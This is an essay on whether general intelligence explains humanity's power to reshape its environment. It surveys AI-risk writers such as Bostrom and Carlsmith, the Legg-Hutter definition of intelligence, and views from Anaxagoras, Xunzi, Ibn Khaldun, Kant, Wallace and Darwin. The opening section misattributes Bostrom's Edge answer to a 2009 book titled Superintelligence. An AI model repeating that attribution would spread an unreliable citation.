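# General Intelligence and the Human Power to Reshape the Environment

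## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Humans have deliberately changed the Earth's surface on a scale that no other animal has approached. Since antiquity, many writers have argued that people farm, mine and build cities because they can reason, plan and learn, and that other animals do far less because they are worse at these things. This explanation has become a common starting point for arguments about artificial intelligence, though evolutionary theorists and archaeologists have proposed serious alternatives.

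The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a modern version of the claim in *Superintelligence* (2009), a short answer to a question that the website Edge put to its contributors. He wrote that humanity owes its dominant position to the ingenuity of its brains, since its muscles and teeth are nothing special. Brains made possible both complex social organization and the accumulation of technical and scientific advances. He added that brain power is arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of human civilization".

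The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave a more guarded version of the claim as the "backdrop" to a longer argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith argues that humans exert an unprecedented degree of intentional control over their environment, as in Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine, a vast open pit in Utah. Something about human minds seems centrally important to this control. Humans plan, learn, communicate, experiment and cooperate in ways that other species cannot, and these abilities, used within inherited culture and technology, let them collectively transform the world.

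The two statements differ over culture. Bostrom treats social organization and technology as products of the brain, whereas Carlsmith lists inherited culture and technology alongside the mental abilities, as the setting in which they work. In a footnote, Carlsmith concedes that the relative roles of intelligence, technology, culture and economic exchange are still unsettled, and that the simple picture might therefore mislead. His version is easier to defend, but it attributes less of human power to intelligence.

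### Senses of general intelligence

General intelligence, in the sense closest to both statements, is the ability to learn, reason, plan and solve problems across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers who wanted to measure it have needed more exact definitions, and these do not always fit the claim.

Psychologists usually use "general intelligence" to mean the *g* factor. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that people who score well on one cognitive test tend to score well on others, however different the tests look, and *g* is the statistical factor that captures this shared variation. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes a reanalysis of more than 400 data sets that found a general component in every one, accounting for around 40% of the differences in people's performance. Single test items correlate less consistently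 than whole tests. *g versus c* (2021), a comparison of individual with group intelligence, mentions that correlations among items are often low, zero or even negative.

Nobody knows what produces *g*, though it may reflect one general ability. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (Schmank, Goring and colleagues, 2019) presents a rival account, Process Overlap Theory, in which different tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes and *g* is merely the statistical result. The more serious difficulty for the claim about human power is that *g* describes differences between people. An ability that every human had equally and no chimpanzee had would contribute nothing to *g*, but it might fully explain why humans build cities.

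Computer scientists needed a definition that would apply to any system at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took the common elements of definitions by psychologists and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their proposal is still a leading candidate; *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts more than 70 earlier definitions that the pair collected and examined. They also gave it a mathematical form. An agent π acts in an environment μ, which sends back observations and a numerical reward, with the total reward capped at 1. Write V(π, μ) for the total reward the agent can expect there. Its intelligence is then

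Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments of this kind and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more: one that takes ten extra bits to describe carries about a thousandth of the weight. The weighting rewards agents that prefer simple hypotheses, as most people do when they continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

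Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and memory, whichever ones an agent has, so their formula refers to none of them. They also distinguish intelligence from success on any one occasion, because a foolish player can win a game by luck. This matters for the human case because Earth is a single environment, while the measure averages over infinitely many. The choice of goal also matters. They remark that if the test were survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on the planet.

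Carlsmith explicitly sets aside the goal-achievement sense. By "more intelligent" he means better at a loose cluster of things such as planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. A good reason to side with him is that if intelligence is just the ability to achieve goals, "humans control their environment because they are intelligent" comes close to "humans can get what they want because they can get what they want". In Carlsmith's sense, the claim could turn out false, because observers can look for planning and learning in an animal without first asking how much of the planet it controls.

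Defining intelligence as a loose cluster of abilities has its own weakness, because more abilities can always be added. Bostrom's "panoply" of cognitive capacities includes creativity, social intuition and wisdom. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ridicules people who equate intelligence with book learning, as if charisma "resided in the kidneys". The criticism is fair, but a broad enough definition can rule out other explanations without showing that they are wrong. For example, the view that humans prevailed because they cooperate well is an alternative to the claim only if cooperation isn't counted as part of intelligence.

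The choice of definition affects whether intelligence can explain differences in power. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. If intelligence means *g*, Alice has more of it and far less power, so individual intelligence cannot explain the gap between them. If it means achieving goals, Bob is much more intelligent when his phone and bank account count as part of him, but his advantage disappears when they count as part of his environment, as culture does for Legg and Hutter. In Carlsmith's sense, both have the human cluster of abilities, Alice somewhat more of it, and the difference in power comes from what thousands of generations left to Bob. The claim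 still holds in this last sense, but as a claim about humans collectively.

### What counts as reshaping the environment

Changes to the environment vary in size and in whether anyone intended them. Mass is one measure of size. In *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020) compared the mass of the solid objects that humans have made and still use, mostly concrete, gravel, bricks and asphalt, with the dry weight of all living things. Humans make up about 0.01% of that living mass. In 1900 the human-made mass was about 3% of the living mass. It then doubled roughly every 20 years, and the two became equal at about 1.1 trillion tonnes in 2020, give or take six years. By then people were adding some 30 billion tonnes a year, which for each person is more than their body weight every week.

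The date of the crossover depends on what is counted. If the water in living things is included, the date moves to around 2037. The total also leaves out soil and rock that miners and builders dig up and discard, so it understates how much of the ground people have moved. Elhacham and colleagues also report that humans have roughly halved the mass of the world's plants since the first agricultural revolution, from about two trillion tonnes to one.

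People planned nearly every road and building in the first total, but nobody planned the second figure, the halving of the world's vegetation. It is the combined result of farmers and loggers clearing particular fields and forests for particular reasons. Climate change was even less intended. Ecologists use the term "ecosystem engineer" for any organism that changes the physical environment of other organisms, whether or not it intends to. The term includes beavers and the photosynthetic microbes that filled the ancient atmosphere with oxygen, a change as large as anything humans have done.

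The size of their effects on the environment, then, does not by itself set humans apart. Carlsmith's phrase "intentional control" means the capacity to bring about many different changes because one wants them, which is narrower than having a large effect. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define power more broadly as the ability to modify one's environment, and cite humanity's capability to alter the planet and its climate as an example. Tonnes of concrete are good evidence of power in either sense, but carbon dioxide emissions are evidence only in the broader sense, because people don't produce them in order to change the climate.

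### Necessity, sufficiency and scaling

The claim that humanity "owes" its position to its brains might mean that humans could not have reached it without them, that brains were enough to reach it, or that more brain power brings more control. Evidence against one of these readings may not count against the others. The meaning of each also depends on whether "intelligence" refers to that of individuals or of groups.

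The necessity claim holds that humans could not have reshaped their environment as they have without general intelligence. It can apply to individuals or to groups. The individual version implies that somebody had to work something out at the important steps, while the group version requires only that the population as a whole could solve new problems, however little any member understood. The individual version would be hard to defend if major techniques had arisen through copying and lucky variation, with nobody understanding why they worked, as some theorists of cumulative culture propose. Refuting the group version would require something more unusual, such as a species without general intelligence that had made comparably varied and deliberate changes, and no such species is known.

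Even critics of the wider picture tend to accept that intelligence was necessary for humans to reshape the environment. The philosopher Magnus Vinding (2017), in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*, calls the brain a necessary but insufficient part of the set of tools that lets humans achieve their goals. But many other things were also necessary, including oxygen. Bostrom contrasts brains with muscles and teeth to ask which difference between humans and other animals mattered, and listing necessary conditions does not identify that difference.

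The much bolder sufficiency claim is that general intelligence alone, given time, is enough to produce this kind of power. This is almost certainly false for a lone individual. Carlsmith grants that a single human, unaided and uneducated, would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Vinding points out that a person with a capable mind but no arms or legs would not escape from lions, and he credits human success to upright walking, dexterous hands and vocal cords, along with a brain that can acquire culture.

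The version about groups is harder to dismiss. The MIRI essay points out that early humans had no steel and no body part hot enough to melt metal, yet their descendants have set off nuclear explosions and edited DNA. They invented guns and money themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor draw the opposite lesson from much the same history. They argue that ancestral and modern humans differ little in biology, so technology and knowledge made modern humans powerful, and intelligence is the wrong thing to look at. But a constant cause can have a growing effect if its products accumulate, so the biological similarity does not settle the matter. The two sides disagree about whether this accumulation follows from intelligence alone or also requires hands, large populations, reliable teaching and a favourable climate.

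Populations with fully modern minds that went for very long periods without gaining power over their surroundings would count against sufficiency, but only if "given time" has some limit. Without a limit, a defender can always reply that such a population needed longer. Unlimited time also causes a second problem. Legg and Hutter observe that an agent with very little intelligence might eventually solve a hard problem by trying a vast number of possible solutions, so the claim has to take speed into account.

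According to the scaling claim, a being or group with more general intelligence will have more power over its environment. Bostrom's remark about the rate-limiting factor suggests this view. The claim requires a way to compare levels of general intelligence. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explicitly assumes, for simplicity, that a single measure can assign a value to any system. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that any such measure is available. They argue that there are too many possible goals and environments, and no non-arbitrary way to weight them into one number. Carlsmith answers that a mansion can still be better than a shack, even though houses also differ in many respects. This answer works for lopsided comparisons but not when each side is better at different things, and Vinding notes that chimpanzees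 outperform humans in some cognitive respects.

Even if species can be clearly ranked by intelligence, their power need not follow that ranking. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Perhaps intelligence gives a species this kind of power only above some threshold, such as the point at which the species can build on its own culture. Vinding doubts that a single threshold on a single axis could explain the difference. If there is a threshold, the necessity claim could be true even if the scaling claim failed across most of the animal kingdom.

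Grace argues that the effect looks weak among individual humans. Geniuses today live much as other people do, and the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years even with the mathematician John von Neumann involved. The Manhattan Project is the stronger evidence, because an inventor can change the surroundings of millions while living in an ordinary house. A better test would compare how much people of differing ability change the world around them when they start from similar positions. If more able people changed it no more than the rest, the claim would fail for individuals.

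Bostrom lists several ways to raise a group's collective intelligence without improving any individual brain, including scientific journals, peer review, better communication and more people. If the scaling claim holds for groups, societies that are better at solving problems jointly should reshape their surroundings more, and repeated cases where they did not would be evidence against it. This test is fair only if researchers can measure a society's problem-solving ability without looking at what it has built, which is very hard.

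### Recursive self-improvement

Discussions of intelligence and power often include an idea that the statistician I. J. Good introduced in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Recursive self-improvement is the general name for a process in which an AI system makes itself or its successor more capable and the gain speeds up the next round of improvement.

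The claim about humans includes no such process. Bostrom brings it up only later in his answer, as one type of scenario for machines, and Carlsmith says he puts less weight on it than some other writers do. Human history does contain a looser kind of feedback. In Vinding's example, better materials help people harvest energy, which leads to better knowledge and better materials again. But humans went from stone tools to particle colliders without redesigning their own brains.

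## Philosophers on reason, hands and society, from antiquity to Kant

Bostrom contrasts human brains with muscles and teeth, and Carlsmith adds inherited culture. Greek philosophers were already debating similar explanations of human power in the fifth century BC. Many writers since then have started from the puzzle of how humans, who have no claws, horns or thick hides, can hunt, ride and yoke animals much stronger than themselves. Some thought humans make up for this weakness with the mind, others with the hand, and others by living in organised communities.

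### Hands and intelligence

Anaxagoras held that humans are the most intelligent animals because they have hands. The view is known mainly through Aristotle, who reported it in a single sentence of *On the Parts of Animals* about a century later in order to reject it. Anaxagoras may have thought that animals learn more about things they can grasp and turn over, but Aristotle does not report the reasoning behind the view.

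Aristotle reverses the order. Humans have hands, he argues, because they are the most intelligent animals. The argument has four premises:

1. Hands are instruments.
2. Nature gives each instrument to an animal that can use it.
3. The hand is an instrument for using further instruments, so it does the work of many organs.
4. The most intelligent animal can put the most instruments to use.

Aristotle concludes that hands belong with the most intelligent animal, the human being. He argues that nature gives organs to the animals that can use them, just as a prudent person would give a flute to someone who already plays rather than teach a flute's owner to play. This adds the lesser thing, the flute, to the greater, the skill. Nature distributes organs this way, he holds, because it always brings about the best of what is possible.

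Aristotle's reply depends on purpose in nature. Without the second premise, the other three are equally consistent with Anaxagoras's view, since an animal could have acquired hands first and become cleverer by using them, just as people who own flutes sometimes learn to play. Aristotle objects only that it is better to give flutes to people who can already play, and this applies to animals only if nature tends towards the better way. His argument does not require a designing god. Earlier in the same work, he compares living things to the products of art but places the cause that shapes them within the living things themselves.

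He also believed that the kinds of animal had always existed, so he was not claiming that intelligence came first in time. Friedrich Engels later revived the hand-first view as a claim about human evolution, which fossils can support or weaken.

Just before his reply to Anaxagoras, Aristotle explains human intelligence by the proportions of the body. He says that other animals with blood are "dwarf-like", and that their bodily matter hampers the movements of the soul. He thinks children are less intelligent than adults for the same reason. The biology is wrong, but it puts Aristotle closer to Anaxagoras than his reply suggests, because both trace intelligence to a feature of the body, though they disagree about which one.

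In *On the Nature of the Gods* (45 BC), a dialogue by the Roman statesman Cicero, Balbus speaks for the Stoics and assigns invention to the mind, perception to the senses and execution to the hands. People use their hands to till fields, weave cloth, work bronze and iron, and build walls and temples. They dig out metals, cut timber for ships, and make use of the elephant's cleverness and the dog's nose. They flood land to make it fertile, and they dam and redirect rivers. Balbus concludes that in this way humans make a kind of second nature within nature.

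Of the ancient passages discussed here, Balbus's comes closest to Carlsmith's "intentional control", because he lists many kinds of changes that people make deliberately. He treats both mind and hands as necessary. He also credits speech with binding people together under law and drawing them out of a savage life. But he offers all this as evidence that the gods made the world for themselves and for humans, so his argument relies on purpose even more than Aristotle's does.

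Cotta, the sceptic in Cicero's dialogue, replies that reason also equips people for crime. Medea planned her murders, and forgers and embezzlers have to think carefully too. Wine usually harms the sick, so a doctor does better to withhold it, and Cotta suggests that kind gods would have withheld reason on the same grounds. He disputes the kindness of the gods but not the power of reason, since planned crimes also show what reason can do.

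### Technical skill and political skill

Sophocles gave a similar list in *Antigone*, staged in Athens about four centuries before Cicero. The chorus sings that nothing is more wonderful than man. He crosses the winter sea and wears away the Earth with his ploughs, year after year. He nets birds, beasts and fish, and he yokes the horse and the mountain bull. He has taught himself speech, thought and the temper that orders a city. He has found shelter from frost and rain, and cures for baffling diseases, but he cannot escape death.

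The chorus attributes all this to skill, which humans taught themselves rather than received from a god. At the end of the song, it turns to law. A man's resourcefulness leads him sometimes to evil and sometimes to good, and his city prospers when he honours its laws and the justice of the gods. The Greek word translated as "wonderful" is darker than the English, and one bilingual edition of Sophocles translates it as "wonderful and frightening". The song is part of a drama about a forbidden burial, and the guard leads Antigone in under arrest as soon as it ends. It is therefore better evidence of an idea familiar to Athenians than of a theory that Sophocles held.

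Protagoras, a travelling teacher of the same period, thought that technical skill was not enough. His account survives in Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*, which may not reflect what he really taught. When Socrates doubts that anyone can teach people to be good citizens, Protagoras answers with a myth. The gods ask Epimetheus to equip the animals. He gives speed to the weak and wings or burrows to the small, so that no kind will die out. He has nothing left for humans, who are naked and unarmed, so his brother Prometheus steals fire and the technical arts for them from the gods' workshop.

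Humans now have the skill to stay alive. They soon invent speech, houses, clothes, shoes and beds, and they get food from the earth. Yet they live scattered, and wild beasts kill them because they lack the art of politics, which includes the art of war. They gather into cities for safety, but they wrong one another there and begin to scatter again. Zeus, afraid that the whole race will die out, sends Hermes to bring them justice and reverence, a kind of respect for others. Hermes asks whether to give these to only a few people, as with medicine, where one doctor serves many patients. Zeus tells him to give them to everyone, because cities cannot exist if only a few people have them.

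Protagoras describes people who have fire, language and inventive minds but still lose to animals, even after they move closer together. Within the story, this is a counterexample to the sufficiency claim. A defender of the claim could answer that political skill is a form of intelligence, and Protagoras does call it wisdom. But he also treats it as a property of groups. A single doctor can treat a whole town, but a city cannot work with one just person among thieves because it depends on how many of its members have the virtue.

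Protagoras then drops the myth and argues directly that people learn this virtue from parents, nurses, schoolteachers and the laws. Because so many people teach it, nobody notices any particular teacher, just as nobody can point to the person who teaches Greek. He imagines a city that could survive only if everyone played the flute. Everyone would teach everyone else, and talent would still vary, but the worst player would be far better than a person who had never learned. This is an early argument for the importance of social learning, or acquiring knowledge or skill from others instead of working it out alone. The comparison with language is a good one, though Protagoras charged fees for teaching and so had a reason to like the conclusion.

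### Xunzi on communities and roles

Xunzi, a Confucian philosopher of the third century BC, attributed human power directly to community. In his ranking of things, fire and water have *qi*, or vital energy, but no life. Plants have life but no awareness, and animals have awareness but no *yi*, a sense of what is right. Humans have all four. They are weaker than oxen and slower than horses, yet Xunzi says they can put both to work because humans can form communities and the animals cannot.

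Xunzi explains this ability with a chain of conditions, which Wang (2023) quotes in Eric Hutton's translation in *For the Common Good*. Humans can form communities because they have *fen*, or divisions, and they can put divisions into practice because they have a sense of right. When people divide themselves according to what is right, they live in harmony. Harmony makes them united, unity gives them more force, and force makes them strong enough to overcome the animals, so they come to live in houses and palaces. In the next lines, Xunzi says this is also how people order the four seasons and control all things.

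The commentary in Stanford University's *Xúnzĭ 荀子* takes "division" here to mean mainly rank within society, but it can also mean the distribution of goods or the drawing of distinctions in thought. Elsewhere Xunzi gives reasons why ranks and shares would make people stronger. People want the same things, and there are too few to go round, so without agreed shares they fight, which leaves everyone poor. Each person also uses the products of a hundred crafts, but even the most capable person cannot practise them all. Settled roles therefore prevent the losses from fighting and let people gain by specialising.

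Xunzi grants awareness to animals and locates the human difference in a sense of right, but his account is a less clear rival to the explanation from intelligence than it seems. The passage ends, in the literal translation from Stanford University, by crediting human success to "being able to know division and duty", and people know things through what Xunzi calls the heart-mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi*, this organ can store seemingly unlimited information, combine it into patterns and tell reasoning from fantasy. It also commands the other organs, which allows people to reform the selfish dispositions they are born with.

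The sage kings of the distant past understood the regular patterns of nature and society, and they left behind rituals that other people could follow. Most people therefore need to learn roles that only a few ever had to work out. This is close to the individual version of the necessity claim, though later generations rely mostly on the group.

The historian Derk Bodde, whom Wang cites, objected that Xunzi knew too little about animals. Bees, ants and many larger animals organise themselves, and Bodde thought toolmaking and speech were better candidates for what separates humans from other animals. His objection refutes the claim that animals cannot form communities. A defender of Xunzi could reply that people assign roles according to shared ideas of what is right, so they can change the roles when circumstances change, which bees cannot do. I find no such defence in Xunzi's own words, and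 it has a drawback, because changing roles to suit new circumstances looks like a use of general intelligence.

Xunzi's chain also has a gap between unity and mastery, because a united crowd still has to know how to tame an ox, and the passage contains nothing about technique. Protagoras' early humans have plenty of technique but no unity, so the two accounts complement each other. They differ politically, since Protagoras used his myth to defend the Athenian practice of letting cobblers and smiths advise on public affairs, whereas Xunzi thought that equal ranks would leave too few goods to go round. Wang sees a path from Xunzi's exalted view of the ruler to authoritarian government.

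### Ibn Khaldun on thought, the hand and cooperation

The North African historian Ibn Khaldun argued in *The Muqaddimah* (1377) that humans survive through thought, the hand and cooperation. He writes that God gave many animals more strength than humans, but gave humans thought and the hand. The hand, guided by thought, practises crafts that supply substitutes for the limbs other animals fight with. Lances replace horns, swords replace claws, and shields replace thick skins. But one person cannot make all these things, or even a day's bread, without the work of smiths, carpenters and potters. People must therefore cooperate to eat and defend themselves.

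In Ibn Khaldun's account, people need thought, hands and companions to survive. Thought without hands would produce no weapons, and a thinking animal with hands but no companions would starve or be eaten. He then addressed the problem that Protagoras raised about the first cities. Weapons protect people from animals but not from each other, since everyone has them, so a society also needs someone with the authority to restrain its members. He knew that bees also follow a leader, but he attributed their order to instinct and human order to thought. This distinction gives him an answer to the kind of objection that Bodde made to Xunzi.

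Ibn Khaldun also treats thought as the source of planning, and holds that whatever people bring about by acting comes about through thought. Someone who wants a roof thinks first of the wall that must hold it up, then of the foundation under the wall, and builds in the opposite order. He says some people can follow longer chains of causes than others. This comes close to claiming that individuals' power over their surroundings scales with how far ahead they can think, though he does not test that relationship. In his account, knowledge also depends on where people live. Leezenberg (2024), in *Ibn Khaldûn, The Muqaddima (1377)*, describes the book's last chapter as treating the sciences in an urban setting.

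### Arts, method and generations

In *Novum Organum* (1620), Francis Bacon compares human societies with each other rather than humans with animals. He contrasts life in the most civilised province of Europe with life in the "wildest and most barbarous districts of New India". He thinks the gap is wide enough to make one man seem a god to another, and says it comes "not from soil, not from climate, not from race, but from the arts", by which he means practical techniques. He argues that printing, gunpowder and the magnetic compass, though their origins were obscure, had changed literature, war and navigation more than any empire or religious sect had.

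Bacon's evidence is thin. He compares only two extremes, accepts the European view of which is which, and does nothing to rule out soil or climate. His form of argument is still important. If peoples with the same natural abilities differ greatly in power, natural ability cannot explain the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor reason similarly about ancestral and modern humans. But, as with *g*, comparing people cannot show how much depends on an ability they all share.

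His preface challenges the sufficiency claim more directly. He imagines people trying to move a huge obelisk with their bare hands. When they fail, they call in more workers, then keep only the strongest, and finally train them like athletes. An onlooker would think them madder at each step, because they need machinery. Bacon thinks scholars make the same mistake when they rely on large numbers of thinkers, exceptional talent or training in logic. He holds that the mind needs instruments as much as the hand does, and that its chief instrument is a method of careful observation and gradual generalisation. On this view, more intelligence, or more intelligent people, adds little power while the method stays bad. An obvious reply is that people had to invent the machinery and the method too. Bacon would accept at least part of this, since he wrote that the art of discovery can improve as discoveries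 accumulate.

René Descartes shared Bacon's practical aim and gave reason a larger part in it. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he proposed replacing the philosophy taught in universities with one that people could use. If people understood fire, water, air and the stars as clearly as they understood craftsmen's trades, he argued, they could make themselves "lords and possessors of nature". He hoped above all for better medicine.

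Descartes also explained why reason should have such wide effects. He called it a universal instrument, useful on every occasion, whereas a bodily organ needs a special arrangement for each kind of action. Many animals do particular things better than people do but show no skill at all in others. He compared them to a clock, which keeps time better than a person can but has no wisdom. He drew the same conclusion about machines, which he thought could never have enough special arrangements to cope with all the situations of life. This is an early version of the idea that generality matters more than skill at any one task. Aristotle had made a similar point about the hand, which he valued because it can use so many other instruments.

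Descartes believed that animals have no reason, so his view supports a sharp divide between humans and other species and gives no grounds for expecting power to rise gradually with intelligence. He also did not think that one reasoner could master nature alone. He needed more experiments than he could perform with his own hands or fund with even a thousand times his income. He therefore asked other researchers to publish what they found, so that each could begin where the last had stopped, "joining the lives and labours of many".

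In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Kant treated this dependence on other people as part of the nature of reason. He argued that the human capacity for reason can develop fully only in the species, not in the individual. Reason, unlike instinct, needs trial, practice and instruction, and one person would have to live enormously long to learn its full use. Because lives are short, it has to develop over a long series of generations, each passing on what it has understood. Nature, he wrote, gave humans no horns, claws or fangs, "but hands only", and left them to provide their own food, shelter and safety. Kant found it strange that early generations should labour on a building that only the latest will live in, but he saw no other way for a species of mortal reasoners to progress.

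Theorists now use the term cumulative culture for knowledge, tools and practices that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. Kant's second thesis is an early version of the idea, but he did not think reason and time were enough to produce it. People also need a motive, and he finds one in their "unsocial sociability". They want company but also want everything their own way, so they compete for rank, wealth and power. Kant compares them to trees in a forest, which grow straight because each has to reach past the others for light. Without rivalry, he argues, people would live like the shepherds of Arcadia, as good-natured as their sheep, and their talents would stay hidden. He thinks people also need a just civil order, because rivalry without law would destroy them.

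Kant imagines Arcadian shepherds who have reason and hands but never reshape their environment, however many generations pass. If such people are possible, reason and hands are not enough to do this, even for groups with unlimited time. But the shepherds are fictional, and Kant gives no evidence that peaceful people stop inventing. Hunger or bad weather might push them to invent as effectively as vanity does.

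Kant's argument also assumes that nature has a purpose. The essay's first thesis is that every natural capacity is bound to develop completely, since otherwise nature would be aimless. Reason cannot develop completely in one lifetime, so it must do so in the species. Without the first thesis, Kant's remarks about short lives and teaching show only that reason can develop over generations, not that it will.

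### Mind, body and group

The table groups these authors by the factor each emphasizes most. Anaxagoras fits least well, because the surviving report is about the cause of human intelligence and refers to power only implicitly.

| Author | Chief factor | What else the author requires |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | Individual mind | Hands, to practise the crafts |
| Sophocles (the chorus) | Individual mind | Law, if skill is to do good |
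| Descartes | Individual mind | Experiments by many people |
| Anaxagoras | Body | Intelligence, as a result of having hands |
| Cicero (Balbus) | Mind and body together | Speech and law |
| Ibn Khaldun | Mind, body and group together | Authority to keep the peace |
| Protagoras | Group | Technical skill, and teaching by everyone |
| Xunzi | Group | Sages who worked out the roles |
| Bacon | Group, through its arts | A sound method of discovery |
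| Kant | Group, over generations | Rivalry under law |

The philosophers who credit the group do so for different reasons. Protagoras and Xunzi emphasize cooperation among people alive at the same time, while Bacon and Kant emphasize what one generation leaves to the next. A society could be good at one and bad at the other. Quarrelsome scholars, for example, may still leave behind an excellent library. None of the ten philosophers treats the mind as irrelevant, so they offer little support for denying the necessity claim. Their support for the sufficiency claim is much weaker, since even Descartes, who gives reason the most credit, thought that it needed many hands and a great deal of money.

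## Writers since Wallace and Darwin on the source of human power

Aristotle's answer to Anaxagoras assumed that nature gives organs to the animals that can use them, and Kant's argument assumed that nature has aims. In 1858 Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace published a theory that needed neither assumption. Natural selection preserves a variation only if it helps the animals that have it to survive or reproduce, so a hand cannot evolve because distant descendants will need one. The old dispute over hands and intelligence became a question about causes and their order, and in any proposed order each step now had to be useful before the next one came.

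### Wallace on clothing, weapons and the mind

In *The Origin of Human Races and the Antiquity of Man* (1864), Wallace applied natural selection to humans several years before Darwin did so in print. The paper begins by arguing that selection acts so severely on other animals because adults get little help from one another and do not divide up their work. A grazing animal that has eaten badly for a day or two falls behind the herd, and a predator kills it. When conditions change, the species' body has to change too. Colder winters favour thicker fur, and a predator that has run out of sheep and must attack buffalo needs stronger claws and teeth.

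Humans escape this pressure in two ways. They help each other, so a person with weak legs or poor eyesight can fish or gather fruit while the fastest hunt, and the sick still get fed. They also change their equipment instead of their bodies. Faced with larger prey, they sharpen their spears, dig pitfalls or form hunting parties. In an ice age they make warmer clothes and build better houses, and if wild food runs short they can plant their own.

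Wallace concluded that selection would then largely stop changing the human body and act on the mind instead. It would favour the traits that led people to make equipment and help one another, including ingenuity, foresight, self-restraint, sympathy and the capacity to act together. He used this to explain why human skeletons match those of apes almost bone for bone while human brains are so much larger. He expected a time when the land would produce only cultivated plants and domestic animals, and natural selection would operate only in the sea.

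According to *Darwin, Wallace, and the Descent of Man*, Darwin wrote to Wallace that the leading idea was "quite new to me". The idea gives intelligence the advantage of speed, since a hunter can make a coat in days, whereas a species needs many generations to grow fur. Wallace overstated the body's escape from natural selection, because new practices can also create new pressures on it, as dairying did when it favoured adults who could digest milk. He was also inconsistent about the cause, crediting "intellect alone" in one passage but giving equal credit to sympathy and moral feeling in his summary. He also took the role of hands for granted.

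Wallace also used the argument to rank human races. He thought harsh northern climates had produced superior minds, and that the peoples whom Europeans were displacing would inevitably die out. His own evidence counts against this ranking. He believed that Europeans had risen from a similar condition within a few centuries, and he quoted a historian who compared New Zealand at the time with Britain when the Romans arrived. He saw no reason to think that brains evolve faster than bodies. If they don't, ancient Britons had much the same minds as Victorians but far less power, so a people's present techniques are poor evidence of its intelligence.

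### A brain larger than early life required

Six years later, Wallace argued that natural selection could not have produced the human brain after all. In *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870), he gave the relative average skull capacities as 10 for apes, 26 for the people he called savages and 32 for Europeans. He noted that Stone Age skulls were about as large as those of living people, and that individual skulls varied so much that the largest Araucanian skull, from South America, exceeded the largest German one in the same collection. He concluded that hunter-gatherers had brains nearly as large as a philosopher's.

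Wallace thought that the peoples he called savages had little use for their large brains. He compared their hunting with that of wolf packs, and their shelters with those of beavers and orang-utans. He reasoned that natural selection gives a species only what helps it in its present struggle, so a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough. The actual brain seemed to him "prepared in advance" for a civilisation that did not yet exist. He saw the same unused capacity in the human hand and voice, and he could not see how a talent for geometry had helped anyone survive. He inferred that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution, much as breeders had guided that of the London dray-horse.

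Wallace had brought purpose back into the explanation of human power, in a stranger form than Aristotle's. Aristotle thought nature gives organs to animals that can already use them, as one would give a flute to someone who can already play. Wallace thought a superior intelligence gave humans their abilities long before they had any use for them.

The weakest part of the argument is its premise that hunter-gatherers need little intelligence. Wallace himself had described in 1864 how spears, traps, clothing and preparation for winter would give people with better minds an advantage. The psychologist Steven Pinker later proposed that abilities which evolved for such practical reasoning also made science and mathematics possible. But part of the puzzle remains even if we reject the idea of a superior intelligence. If people had brains of modern size long before they had farms or cities, brain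 size alone cannot explain when they gained their power.

### Darwin's three causes

In *The Descent of Man* (1871, revised in 1874), Darwin replied that early humans had used their brains a great deal. He wrote that even people with the simplest technology were "the most dominant animal that has ever appeared on this earth" and had spread more widely than any other highly organised animal. He attributed this dominance to the combination of their intellectual faculties, social habits and bodily structure.

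Darwin listed language, weapons, traps, canoes and fire under intellect. Fire made tough roots digestible and poisonous ones harmless. He quoted the American philosopher Chauncey Wright, who suggested that even the slightest skill in language might require more brain power than the greatest skill in anything else. If so, the surplus brain power Wallace described largely disappears, because everyone who talks is using it. Darwin said he could not understand why Wallace thought selection would have stopped at a brain slightly better than an ape's.

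Darwin's account of the body answers Wallace's point about the hand. Throwing a stone as accurately as the people of Tierra del Fuego did requires a firm stance and fine coordination of hand, arm and shoulder, and chipping flint requires long practice. Darwin thought that a creature with hands good enough for these tasks would have the mechanical skill to make almost anything that a civilised person makes. Selection for throwing and chipping could therefore produce a hand capable of watchmaking without anyone preparing it for that use, and the same reasoning can apply to a brain.

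Darwin also proposed that some ancestral primate began to spend less time in trees, and that walking upright then freed its hands from supporting the body. In his account, better hands made weapons more useful, and weapons reduced the need for large canine teeth. He called the free use of the hands "partly the cause and partly the result" of upright posture. Because these causes reinforced each other, his account does not fully support either Aristotle or Anaxagoras.

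Darwin suggested that human physical weakness, which had puzzled Protagoras and Xunzi, might have been useful. An animal as strong as a gorilla could defend itself alone and might never have become social. Descent from a weaker creature might therefore have been "an immense advantage", because it favoured living in groups, which in turn favoured sympathy and other mental qualities. This is speculative, but it explains how humans could have overcome their weakness without a gift from the gods.

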